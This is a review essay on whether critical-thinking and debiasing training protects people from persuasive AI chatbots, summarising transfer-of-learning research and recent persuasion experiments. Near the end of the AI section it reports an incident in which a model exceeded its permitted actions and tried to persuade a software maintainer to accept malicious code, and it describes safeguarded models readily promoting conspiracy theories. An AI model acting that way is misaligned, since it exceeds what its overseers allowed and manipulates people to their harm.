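# Does critical-thinking and debiasing training help people resist persuasive AI?

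## What it means for training to transfer

People ask chatbots about purchases, illnesses, elections and quarrels with relatives, and the answers sometimes change what people think or do. Long before chatbots could argue well, teachers and employers tried to protect people from bad reasoning and manipulation with critical-thinking courses, games about cognitive bias, videos on propaganda techniques and drills in spotting fraudulent email. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether such training also helps people resist a persuasive AI system.

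There are grounds to doubt that critical-thinking training will transfer to persuasive AI, because more than a century of research on learning has found that people often fail to use a skill outside the setting where they learned it. Popular advice tends to assume that the training will transfer. In *How to Outsmart an AI*, Zeller (2026) reminds readers of the magazine *Skeptic* that fortune tellers used to collect village gossip before a sitting and pass it off as second sight, and suggests that the sceptic's tools may also help people recognise and resist manipulation by AI. That hope is reasonable, since a tactic such as flattery is the same whether a person or an AI uses it.

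Recognising manipulation is also different from resisting it. People recognise a manipulation attempt when they notice or name it, and resist it when it doesn't change what they believe or do. A shopper can know that a salesman is flattering them and still be swayed into buying the coat.

### Kinds of training

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) sorts ways to improve decisions into three approaches: changing the incentives, changing how a choice is presented, and training the person who decides. Training is attractive here because a trained person would still have its protection in a private conversation with a chatbot, where the company that runs the chatbot controls most of what appears on the screen and no teacher or regulator is present.

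Debiasing training aims to reduce a systematic error of judgement, such as confirmation bias, the habit of seeking out and favouring evidence for what one already believes. Critical-thinking instruction is broader. Students practise analysing arguments and weighing evidence, often over a whole course. Inoculation, also called prebunking, takes its name and logic from vaccination. The teacher warns people of a persuasion attempt and shows them a weakened example, with its refutation, before they meet the real one. The psychologist William McGuire developed the theory in the 1960s. AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them. A warning is a short notice that a source may be wrong or may be trying to persuade, and it may involve no teaching.

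### Identical elements

Transfer is the effect of training on tasks, settings or times other than those of the lesson. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, acknowledge that no sharp line divides it from ordinary learning, since even a quiz on the lesson may come a day later. The interesting cases are those that nobody would call ordinary learning. For example, a student who gets the grammar right on an English test has learned some grammar, and would show transfer by also using it when speaking at home.

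In a classic experiment from *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) had five people practise marking every word on a page that contained both an *e* and an *s*, until they were considerably better at it. Before and after the practice, the participants also marked words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and capital *A*s on a sheet of random capitals. Some of the gain carried over to these other tasks, more in speed than in accuracy, but much of it did not. Accuracy improved most for the pairs *s*–*p* and *e*–*r*, each of which shares a letter with the practised pair.

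Another participant spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs and cut their errors from 22 to 11. The same person then marked other parts of speech slightly faster than before the training, but their errors rose from 15 to 50. Thorndike and Woodworth warned against taking any individual record too seriously, and the whole series is tiny by present standards.

Thorndike and Woodworth's explanation has outlasted their data. They proposed that practice at one task helps with another to the extent that the two share identical elements, such as the letter to look for, the column width or the eye movements. On this view, there is no general power of observation that grows with exercise. Thorndike later compared pupils who had taken Latin, which schools then prized for disciplining the mind, with pupils who had not, and found no advantage in their other subjects. Perkins and Salomon recount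 that when computer programming entered schools with a similar promise, several experiments found no benefit for general problem solving.

The same review has successes in it too. Children who learned to monitor their own understanding while reading carried the habit into social studies and mathematics. To accommodate both kinds of result, Perkins and Salomon keep the idea of identical elements but allow the elements to be abstract. Arteries and power lines have nothing visible in common, yet both branch because something has to reach every point of a region. They then distinguish two routes by which a skill travels:

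- On the "low road", a familiar-looking situation triggers a well-practised response almost automatically, as when a car driver climbs into a rented truck and finds the steering wheel where it should be.
- On the "high road", a person deliberately looks for the general pattern and asks what earlier knowledge might fit. This can bridge very distant subjects, but it takes time and effort.

Both routes look difficult for someone talking to a chatbot. Low-road transfer depends on the new situation resembling the training, and a friendly conversation about pensions doesn't much resemble a worksheet of misleading headlines. High-road transfer requires the person to stop in the middle of a pleasant conversation and think about its structure. Both difficulties can be overcome, but if a course addresses neither, any transfer will be a matter of luck.

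Psychologists call transfer near when the new situation resembles the training and far when it doesn't. The difference is one of degree, and a test can be near in one respect and far in another. In *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) attributed the century-long stalemate over far transfer to a failure to specify which respect was at issue. They set out nine dimensions, six of which describe the context: the field of knowledge, the place, the time elapsed, the purpose (schoolwork or daily life), the social situation, and the form of the task, such as speech or a written test. *Transfer* (2020), a review for biology teachers, illustrates the scheme with a student who takes introductory genetics and then, over the winter holiday, discusses with a relative the odds that the relative's baby will have brown eyes. The conversation is close to the course in subject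 matter and time, but far from it in setting (a family gathering rather than a lecture hall) and form (a chat rather than an exam).

For training against manipulation, five kinds of distance matter most. Suppose a class spends an hour on the tricks of advertisers.

| Distance | A test close to the lesson | A test far from it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | More adverts | A chatbot's case for a tax policy |
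| Setting | The same classroom | A phone on the bus home |
| Delay | Ten minutes | Three months |
| Cue | "Use what you have just learned" | No reminder |
| Outcome | Naming the trick | Judging the argument soundly, or declining to buy |

A cue is a reminder at the moment of decision that the situation calls for a taught skill. The row on outcomes covers recognition, judgement and behaviour. One researcher might test a class on new adverts ten minutes after the training, and another might check three months later what the class members bought. Both could report that the training "transferred", but they would mean very different things. Barnett and Ceci concluded that it makes no sense to give a single figure for the size of far transfer. They found substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but the critical conditions for many key questions had not been tested.

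### From the lesson to its use

The biology review breaks transfer into steps. A learner has to notice that earlier knowledge is relevant, recall it accurately, and apply it to the new case. Between recalling and applying a skill, the person also has to want to use it, which is easy to forget in a classroom. Suppose someone who has taken a course on manipulation asks a chatbot about insurance, and the chatbot recommends an expensive policy while praising the user's prudence at every turn.

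Noticing can fail because the praise passes for good manners. Beginners in any subject tend to sort problems by surface features rather than by underlying structure, as experts do, so they may see only a conversation about insurance. The user is also busy comparing premiums and has little attention to spare. Recall can fail if the course was long ago or offered little practice, so that the user senses something odd but can't remember what the teacher advised. The wish to act can fail because checking is tedious, praise is pleasant, and old habits are strong. Application can fail when the user decides that every figure the chatbot gives must be a trick and rejects the accurate ones too, which can look like successful resistance. Even a user who completes all four steps may still end up liking the expensive policy a little more than before.

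Of these steps, noticing has the most striking experimental evidence. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a puzzle in which a doctor must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays affect neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Fewer than one in ten students found this solution without help.

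In their fourth experiment, 27 students first memorised three stories as a supposed test of recall. In one story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but mines on the roads will explode under any large force, so he splits his army into small groups that converge along different roads. After a short break, the students received the tumour puzzle. Twelve of them also read that one of the earlier stories might give them a hint, but weren't told which story or how it was connected. Eleven of the twelve (92%) solved the puzzle. Of the fifteen students who weren't told about a hint, three (20%) solved it, two of them only partly. Those two reported that they hadn't thought of using the stories.

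Forgetting doesn't explain the gap, because the groups remembered the general's story about equally well, on average 32 and 34 of its 43 statements. Most people didn't use what they remembered.

The sample was only 27 students, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight. In Gick and Holyoak's next experiment, with no distracting stories to memorise, 43% solved the puzzle before any hint and 76% by the end. But the basic pattern has held up. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and found that people without the hint did no better than people who had never read the story. Bauernschmidt likens the task to remembering to carry out an intention, which is different from remembering a fact. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that spontaneous transfer is much rarer when the two problems come from different fields and look dissimilar.

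Teachers can make transfer somewhat more likely. In later work by Gick and Holyoak, people who produced a good summary of the principle behind a first problem did better on a second. Giving people the principle, or asking them to summarise it, didn't help, according to *Transfer*. Several examples that differed on the surface but shared the same structure did help. If that holds for manipulation, people will learn to recognise false urgency better by seeing it in a sales call, a charity appeal and a chat window than by reading a definition.

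The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who founded the study of cognitive bias with Amos Tversky, thought debiasing had little chance of working because people have trouble noticing when to apply their training. In a 2018 interview quoted in *Rewiring decision-making* (Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti, 2024), he granted that very long training might help a person cue reasoning, but said, "Unfortunately, the world doesn't provide cues." He added that most people drop the rules in the heat of an argument. Early studies gave him some support. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019), which describes a field test with business students meant to answer this objection, reports that early training reliably improved reasoning in particular domains. That training often failed on new problems, unless it was as extensive as a statistics course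 or the trainees knew they were being tested.

The objection is stronger for a persuasive chatbot than for an ordinary business decision, because a company that wants its chatbot to sell something has a motive to keep reminders out. In ordinary business decisions, reminders are merely absent.

In experiments on warnings, a warning that people read just before the test is a cue rather than a lasting skill. If it works, as it might before a political conversation with a chatbot, then people can defend themselves when reminded to, much as Gick and Holyoak's students could solve the puzzle once they had the hint. We can't infer from this what the same people will do a month later without the warning. Warnings could still be useful if a platform showed one every time, but the protection would depend on the platform continuing to do so.

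### Better judgement or more doubt

Training can also appear to work when it has only made people more suspicious. Discernment is the ability to tell true claims from false ones, or sound arguments from unsound ones. General scepticism is lower belief in all claims, whether true or false. Researchers can't distinguish the two with a test that contains only false claims, because both lead people to believe fewer false claims.

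Suppose a hypothetical person reads 100 true claims and 100 false ones. Before training, they believe 80 of the true claims and 40 of the false ones. After training A, they believe 70 true claims and 30 false ones; after training B, they believe 80 and 25. Judged only on the false claims, both courses look good, with drops of 10 and 15.

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse decisions made under uncertainty, separates the two effects. It supposes that every claim strikes the reader as more or less plausible, that true claims strike the reader as more plausible on average, and that the reader believes whatever passes a certain threshold. Plausibility varies within each group along a bell curve. The measure called d-prime (*d′*) is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

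*d′* = *z*(share of true claims believed) − *z*(share of false claims believed)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes roughly 1. Before training, *d′* is 0.842 − (−0.253), or about 1.10. Random guessing gives a *d′* of 0. A separate value, *c*, measures the threshold and equals minus the average of the two *z* values. A higher *c* means the person is more reluctant to believe.

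| | True claims believed | False claims believed | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| After training A | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| After training B | 80 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 1.52 | −0.08 |

Training A made the person more skeptical of all claims, whether true or false. Their ability to tell true from false did not improve, and even fell very slightly. Training B also made the person a little more skeptical, but its main effect was to make them better at telling true claims from false ones.

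Doubting every claim more helps when a source is mostly wrong and hurts when it is mostly right. With equal numbers of true and false claims, the person judges 140 of the 200 correctly both before and after training A. If 180 of the claims were false, training A would raise the score from 124 to 140, but if 180 were true, it would lower the score from 156 to 140. Training B raises the score in all three cases. A fair test of resistance to chatbots therefore has to include honest, accurate answers as well as manipulative ones.

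Three other terms recur in experiments on training. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. It has the same form as *d′*, but it usually compares trained people with untrained ones, whereas *d′* here compares true claims with false ones. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that would capture the true value 95% of the time if a study were repeated many times. Preregistration means that researchers put their hypotheses and planned analysis on record before they see the data, which makes it harder to search for a favourable result afterwards.

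## How conversational AI changes minds

Training people to spot manipulation can help them against a chatbot only if the chatbot uses tactics they have learned to notice. Such training has mostly focused on advertisers, propagandists and swindlers, who rely on flattery, fear, false urgency and bad logic. But recent experiments suggest that chatbots change people's views on politics and conspiracy theories mainly by very quickly supplying a lot of relevant information on one side of the question.

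### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Software randomly paired each participant with an AI or a person, and nobody told them which. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

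The researchers took care to find good human persuaders and motivate them. They started with ordinary online workers, then ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 such workers and invited back roughly the best tenth. They recruited 56 competitive debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and let them pick the positions they expected to argue best. They also hired 19 canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The best in each group, except the ordinary workers, could win £1,000.

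| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best of the tournament | 87 | Three hours of practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About eight more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
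| AI models | 6 | An instruction to provide information | About 13 |

The AI models were more persuasive than every human group. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

The unusually thorough coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see which of their own conversations had been persuasive, and look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

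Making the AI write shorter messages more slowly worked much better. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The fourth experiment measured how much people donated to the charity Save the Children after talking to a human or an AI persuader. The humans were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. After the conversation, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The sums were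 small, but people were giving up real money, and the canvassers knew the cause well.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When people who had taken part in the charity experiment received a new bonus, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. A single conversation therefore seems most dangerous when people make a decision right at the end of it, such as whether to buy something or donate.

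### Many claims in little time

Speed may matter so much because a faster AI can make more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 claims in a typical AI conversation but only about 12 when they slowed the AI down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. Participants also rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it. Their sense of being understood fell too, but by only about half as much.

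Thirteen groups is not many, and slowing the AI changed several things at once, including how long people had to think. The data also can't show why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one point a reader cares about. People might also assume that a long list means a strong case, without weighing each claim.

An earlier and larger study also suggests that information makes conversational AI more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 91,000 conversations between UK adults and 19 language models on 707 political issues. They randomly assigned the models different instructions on how to persuade. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models simply told to be as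 persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's own experiences, both did worse than the simple instruction, despite their good reputation among human campaigners. Tailoring the argument to the individual's attitudes and background added less than half a point on average. The number of checkable claims per conversation, which the researchers call information density, explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions.

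Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Automated fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the model was told to use information and 78% when it was given other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps accuracy falls because a model told to keep producing facts runs out of accurate ones.

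In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. This suggests that listeners noticed very little of the inaccuracy during the conversation.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested the role of information more directly by removing possible causes of persuasion one at a time. Their 2,193 American participants each believed a conspiracy theory, and in most conditions an AI argued against it. The AI remained about as effective when the researchers told participants beforehand that it would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, had the AI write half as much, or replaced the conversation with a single personalized message. Only instructing the AI to persuade without facts or arguments substantially weakened the effect.

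The result for shorter messages is slightly at odds with the idea that persuasion depends entirely on volume. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory may never have heard a good answer to their particular reasons, so a few well-chosen facts could produce most of the effect. The advance notice did not make people resist, which is also relevant to defences. But the AI was arguing against beliefs that were mostly false, so resisting it would usually have been a mistake.

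### The same method for false beliefs

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuading people with facts favors the truth, which should have more good facts on its side. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued either for it or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version, with its safeguards, promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and almost as effectively.

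The results did favour truth in two ways. Arguments against a theory were more likely to produce very large changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and reported how likely they would be to share it. Debunking made them much less willing to share posts in favour of the theory, while promotion had little effect on sharing, even where it had raised belief a good deal. These were mock posts that nobody published, but the result suggests that people's beliefs can change without a matching change in what they do.

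Corrections also worked. In a second conversation after the first experiment, an AI told the misled participants what had happened and rebutted the false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This was an ideal correction because it was immediate and addressed exactly what each person had just heard, and few people misled by a chatbot at home will get one like it.

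The researchers also tried telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The effect of promoting a theory fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while the effect of debunking hardly changed. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't, and often argued against it instead. In the rest, it still raised belief, using mostly true claims.

Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. A chatbot can mention suggestive facts, leave out the context that explains them, and let the reader draw the wrong conclusion. Even without the truth instruction, the quarter of promoting conversations with the highest accuracy scores raised belief by about 11 points. A reader could check each of such a chatbot's claims, find nearly all of them correct, and still end up with a false belief.

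People who trusted AI more shifted their views further toward whichever position the chatbot argued for. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a course that only lowered trust in AI might leave students less persuaded by a misleading chatbot while also making them learn less from an accurate one.

### Arguing back

People also seem to resist persuasion less when they think it comes from an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or in the evening. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies, which always opposed the participant's initial position. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

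Tomaino traces this to a belief that AI is hard to persuade. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many described its position as fixed or programmed, which would give them little reason to argue with it. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala and Lu found something similar in politics. People were more receptive to the other side's message when they thought it came from an AI.

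This is a problem for any defence that depends on counterarguing. Inoculation, for instance, gives people a refutation in advance, but someone who doesn't argue back may never use it, even if they remember the lesson well.

Speed makes matters worse, because at 37 claims in 14 minutes, a reader has less than 25 seconds for each claim, including time to type a response. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people didn't know whether their partner was an AI, so the AI's lead didn't depend on how it was labelled. When people know they are talking to a chatbot, both problems could occur together.

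A fairly simple remedy may be to teach people that the point of arguing with a chatbot is to test the claim, whether or not they convince it. But exercise times are a mild subject, and people may argue harder with an AI about things they care about.

### What a lesson could catch

Suppose a chatbot argues that a city should scrap a new bus lane. It says car journeys on the road now take four minutes longer, the lane cost twice its budget, and two shops have closed since it opened. All of this is true, but the chatbot doesn't mention that bus journeys are ten minutes shorter, that most people on the road travel by bus, or that both shops had announced their closure before the work began.

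A student who has learned to look for personal attacks, frightening language and false dilemmas will find none here. A good critical-thinking course also covers selective evidence, so in principle the student knows the concept. But catching an omission takes a different skill and more effort than spotting a trick like a personal attack, because the missing fact isn't in the text. The student has to know something about the bus lane already or find out.

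Knowing the subject seems to help a little. In the first two experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. But it was still a clear lead, and nobody can be well informed about everything they might ask a chatbot.

The more promising habits therefore bring in information from outside the conversation. A person can look for the best case on the other side, ask what a fair summary would have included, or check the conclusion with an independent source instead of checking only the individual claims. Delaying the decision may also help, since the effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, about two-fifths of the immediate effect remained a month later. None of these experiments taught participants such habits, so the value of these habits against a chatbot is a guess based on how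 the persuasion works.

Lessons about tricks could still be useful when a chatbot steers shoppers towards a sponsored product or flatters its users, because it may do things that students can learn to recognise. Training can't aim to make people resist facts in general, because chatbots can promote a false conspiracy theory or talk people out of one in the same way, by giving them a lot of information.

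### Outside the experiment

All of these experimenters paid people to read a chatbot's messages, but people are rarely paid to do so in ordinary life. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that persuasion has two steps, since people have to receive a message before they can accept it. AI does well in experiments on the second step. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in tests with 19,145 people. Getting people to receive the message is much harder. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports an estimate that includes the cost of reaching people and gives AI only a modest advantage, at $48 to $75 per persuaded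 voter compared with $100 for traditional methods.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion in the US midterm elections of November 2026 and found very few. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of them. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for most of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence, because ads don't involve conversation with an AI and many other things affect elections. The low reply rate is more informative because it concerns chatbot conversations, which do so well in experiments.

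The most reassuring evidence comes from a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

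The open conversation confirms that AI can persuade people who sit down to discuss a subject with it. The stealth result shows that this matters little when the subject seldom comes up or gets only passing attention. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. That seems right for mass political persuasion.

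Someone who asks a chatbot which treatment to choose or whether to leave a job is already giving it the attention that political campaigns struggle to get, and may act on the answer the same day. A training course built around political propaganda would prepare people for the encounters in which they are least likely to be listening. An AI may also approach people first. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an incident that summer in which a model, trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, went outside its permitted actions and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code.

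## A debiasing game tested on an unannounced business decision

If a chatbot persuades mainly by presenting many facts for one side, it helps to ask what would count against its conclusion. Confirmation bias makes people bad at this even when nobody is trying to persuade them. A computer game developed for American intelligence analysts trains people to resist this bias. Business students who had played it did better on a later decision that they hadn't been told was a test.

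### How the game teaches

In *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player is an amateur detective who has to find a missing neighbour and clear her name in a fraud at the pharmaceutical company where she works. The player's decisions invite three kinds of error. Eight decisions invite confirmation bias. Others invite the fundamental attribution error, which is explaining what people do by their character when their situation explains it better. The third error is the bias blind spot, people's belief that they are less biased than their peers.

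Each of the three levels ends with a review. Experts explain the biases and give real examples, such as the analysts who concluded before the Iraq War that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Players then see how biased their own decisions were and how they could have avoided the errors. Finally, they practise on new problems and get immediate feedback.

In one practice problem, someone bakes a cake with margarine, honey and brown flour in place of the usual ingredients. The cake turns out well, and they suspect the honey is the reason. The game teaches players to bake another cake with the margarine and brown flour but with sugar instead of honey, because only that could show that the honey made no difference. Most people's first thought is to bake with honey again. The game also teaches players who suspect that somebody is an extravert to ask questions that might reveal an introvert.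 To test a rule such as "cheap shops sell bad fruit", players should look for a cheap shop with good fruit.

### The game against a video

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to play the game or watch a 30-minute video about the same three biases. The 243 people who finished the laboratory session took bias tests just before and just after the training, and 196 of them took another test online eight weeks later.

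| | Game | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in overall bias, immediately | 46% | 19% |
| Fall in overall bias, after two months | 35% | 20% |
| Effect on confirmation bias, immediately (*d*) | 1.09 | 0.38 |
| Effect on confirmation bias, after two months (*d*) | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Score for recognising biases, before training (out of 100) | 36 | 35 |
| Score for recognising biases, immediately after | 59 | 69 |

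The *d* values here measure how much the same people changed from before to after training, so they aren't directly comparable with differences between trained and untrained groups.

In the last row, people who watched the video became better at recognising the biases and telling them apart than people who played the game, but their own answers remained more biased. Someone designing a course on manipulation who tested only recognition would therefore have chosen the video, which was less effective at reducing bias.

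The researchers also tested for transfer by including six kinds of confirmation-bias problem, only three of which the game taught. Immediately after playing, people had improved about equally on the taught kinds (*d* = 0.78) and the untaught kinds (0.79). Two months later, the gains were 0.24 for the taught kinds and 0.65 for the untaught kinds. It's odd that the taught skills would fade more, but Morewedge and colleagues found no significant difference between the two at that point after accounting for starting scores. There is also some doubt about the grouping, because they counted a card puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason as untaught, while Sellier and colleagues later listed it among those the game teaches. All the problems were short test questions, so this is near transfer.

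The experiment had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much people improved simply by taking the tests again. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, describe another experiment in which people who had watched an unrelated video were less biased eight weeks later than right after it, although they improved less than people who had played the games. In Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2020), *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning*, people who watched someone else play a sister game improved more than a group that took the tests twice with only a five-minute break between them. The sister game targets other biases, but the result suggests that practice with the tests doesn't explain all of the improvement.

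### Carter Racing

Sellier and colleagues ran their field test at HEC Paris, a business school. The school offered 318 graduate students on three programmes free training that it said could improve their "managerial decision-making ability", and all but two volunteered. Each volunteer signed up for one session within a 20-day period and played the game for 80 to 100 minutes.

The students also had to solve a business case in one of their regular courses. The case wasn't on the syllabus, different staff ran the course and the training, and nobody mentioned a connection. Because of how the sessions happened to be scheduled, some students had already played the game when they got the case and others hadn't, so the researchers could compare the two groups. After excluding 26 students who might have known the case, they had 182 trained students and 108 untrained ones. Kahneman expected training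 to fail in situations like this, where nobody reminds people of it.

The case, a modified version of one called "Carter Racing", is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* on a cold morning in 1986. In it, the student runs a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race or withdraw. Withdrawing is sure to cost a substantial amount. Racing looks profitable, but the day is cold and the engine might fail.

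One graph shows the temperatures at which engines failed in earlier races, with no clear pattern. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, shows the temperatures of the races without a failure. Students have to combine the two to see that failure is almost certain in the cold. A student who already leans towards racing can look at the first graph, find nothing alarming, and stop there.

Of the untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the trained students. The training seems to have helped, but most of the trained students still made the wrong decision.

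### Correcting the headline figure

Many accounts of this experiment overstate the effect. In the journal's first typeset version, Sellier and colleagues wrote that trained students were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution. But 72.2% of untrained students and 58.8% of trained students chose it, a difference of 13.4 percentage points, which is 19% of 72.2. The abstract on the journal's website now has 19%, and Korteling and colleagues were already using that figure in 2021. The 29% figure still circulates, partly because Sellier and colleagues repeated it in their 2024 essay for a general audience.

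Training changed the decision of about 13 in every 100 students. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 2 to 24 in every 100, so the true benefit could be very small or quite large.

### Who trained early, and how early

The researchers didn't randomly decide who trained first. Keener or more careful students might have picked earlier sessions, and perhaps would have done better on the case even without the training. The trained students scored slightly higher (2.44 against 2.18) on a three-question test of whether people stop to check an intuitive answer. They took that test after the case, so the training could have raised their scores, or the groups could have differed from the start. The effect on the decision remained when the researchers adjusted for these scores and for grades, work experience and other characteristics.

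A better check is to compare students who trained just before the case with those who trained just after it, since people who chose sessions a day or two apart are probably similar.

| Students compared | Number | Untrained who raced | Trained who raced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 290 | 72.2% | 58.8% |
| Trained within 3 days of the case | 94 | 72.7% | 48.0% |
| Trained within 2 days | 75 | 76.0% | 48.0% |
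| Trained within 1 day | 50 | 85.7% | 50.0% |

The gap grew as the window narrowed, whereas it should have shrunk if early sign-up explained the result. The smallest group has only 50 students, so its 36-point gap is very imprecise, but this check makes early sign-up a much less plausible explanation.

The evidence that the benefit lasted is weaker. Sellier and colleagues compared students who had trained up to 11 days before the case with 57 who had trained 43 to 52 days before it. In the first group 56.8% chose to race, and in the second 63.2% did. The difference could be due to chance, and the researchers concluded that the effect was no weaker after the longer delay. But all the training took place within 20 days, so the sessions had been over for weeks when the second group saw the case. Their only untrained classmates would have been people who missed their session, which leaves almost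 nobody on the same course to compare them with. Their 63.2% is also only nine points below the untrained students' rate, and with 57 people that gap could easily be chance. The well-controlled part of the experiment covers a delay of one to three days.

### Better reasoning or more caution

Withdrawing was the right answer in this case, so a student who had just become more cautious would do as well as one who had learned to weigh evidence. Tests that contain only false claims have the same weakness. A second case in which the evidence favoured racing would have helped tell these two explanations apart, but the students saw only one case.

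Sellier and colleagues considered this possibility. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, but the effect of training was still barely significant (*p* = 0.047) when they controlled for confidence. This is somewhat reassuring, but confidence is a poor measure of caution because people can be confident in a cautious choice.

Two coders, who didn't know which students had trained, counted the arguments for and against racing in the students' written justifications. Trained students gave an average of 1.45 arguments for racing, compared with 2.07 among untrained students. They gave slightly more arguments against it, 1.23 compared with 1.08, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Sellier and colleagues infer that the training worked by reducing the search for supporting evidence, but they acknowledge that the students may have decided first and found their reasons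 afterwards.

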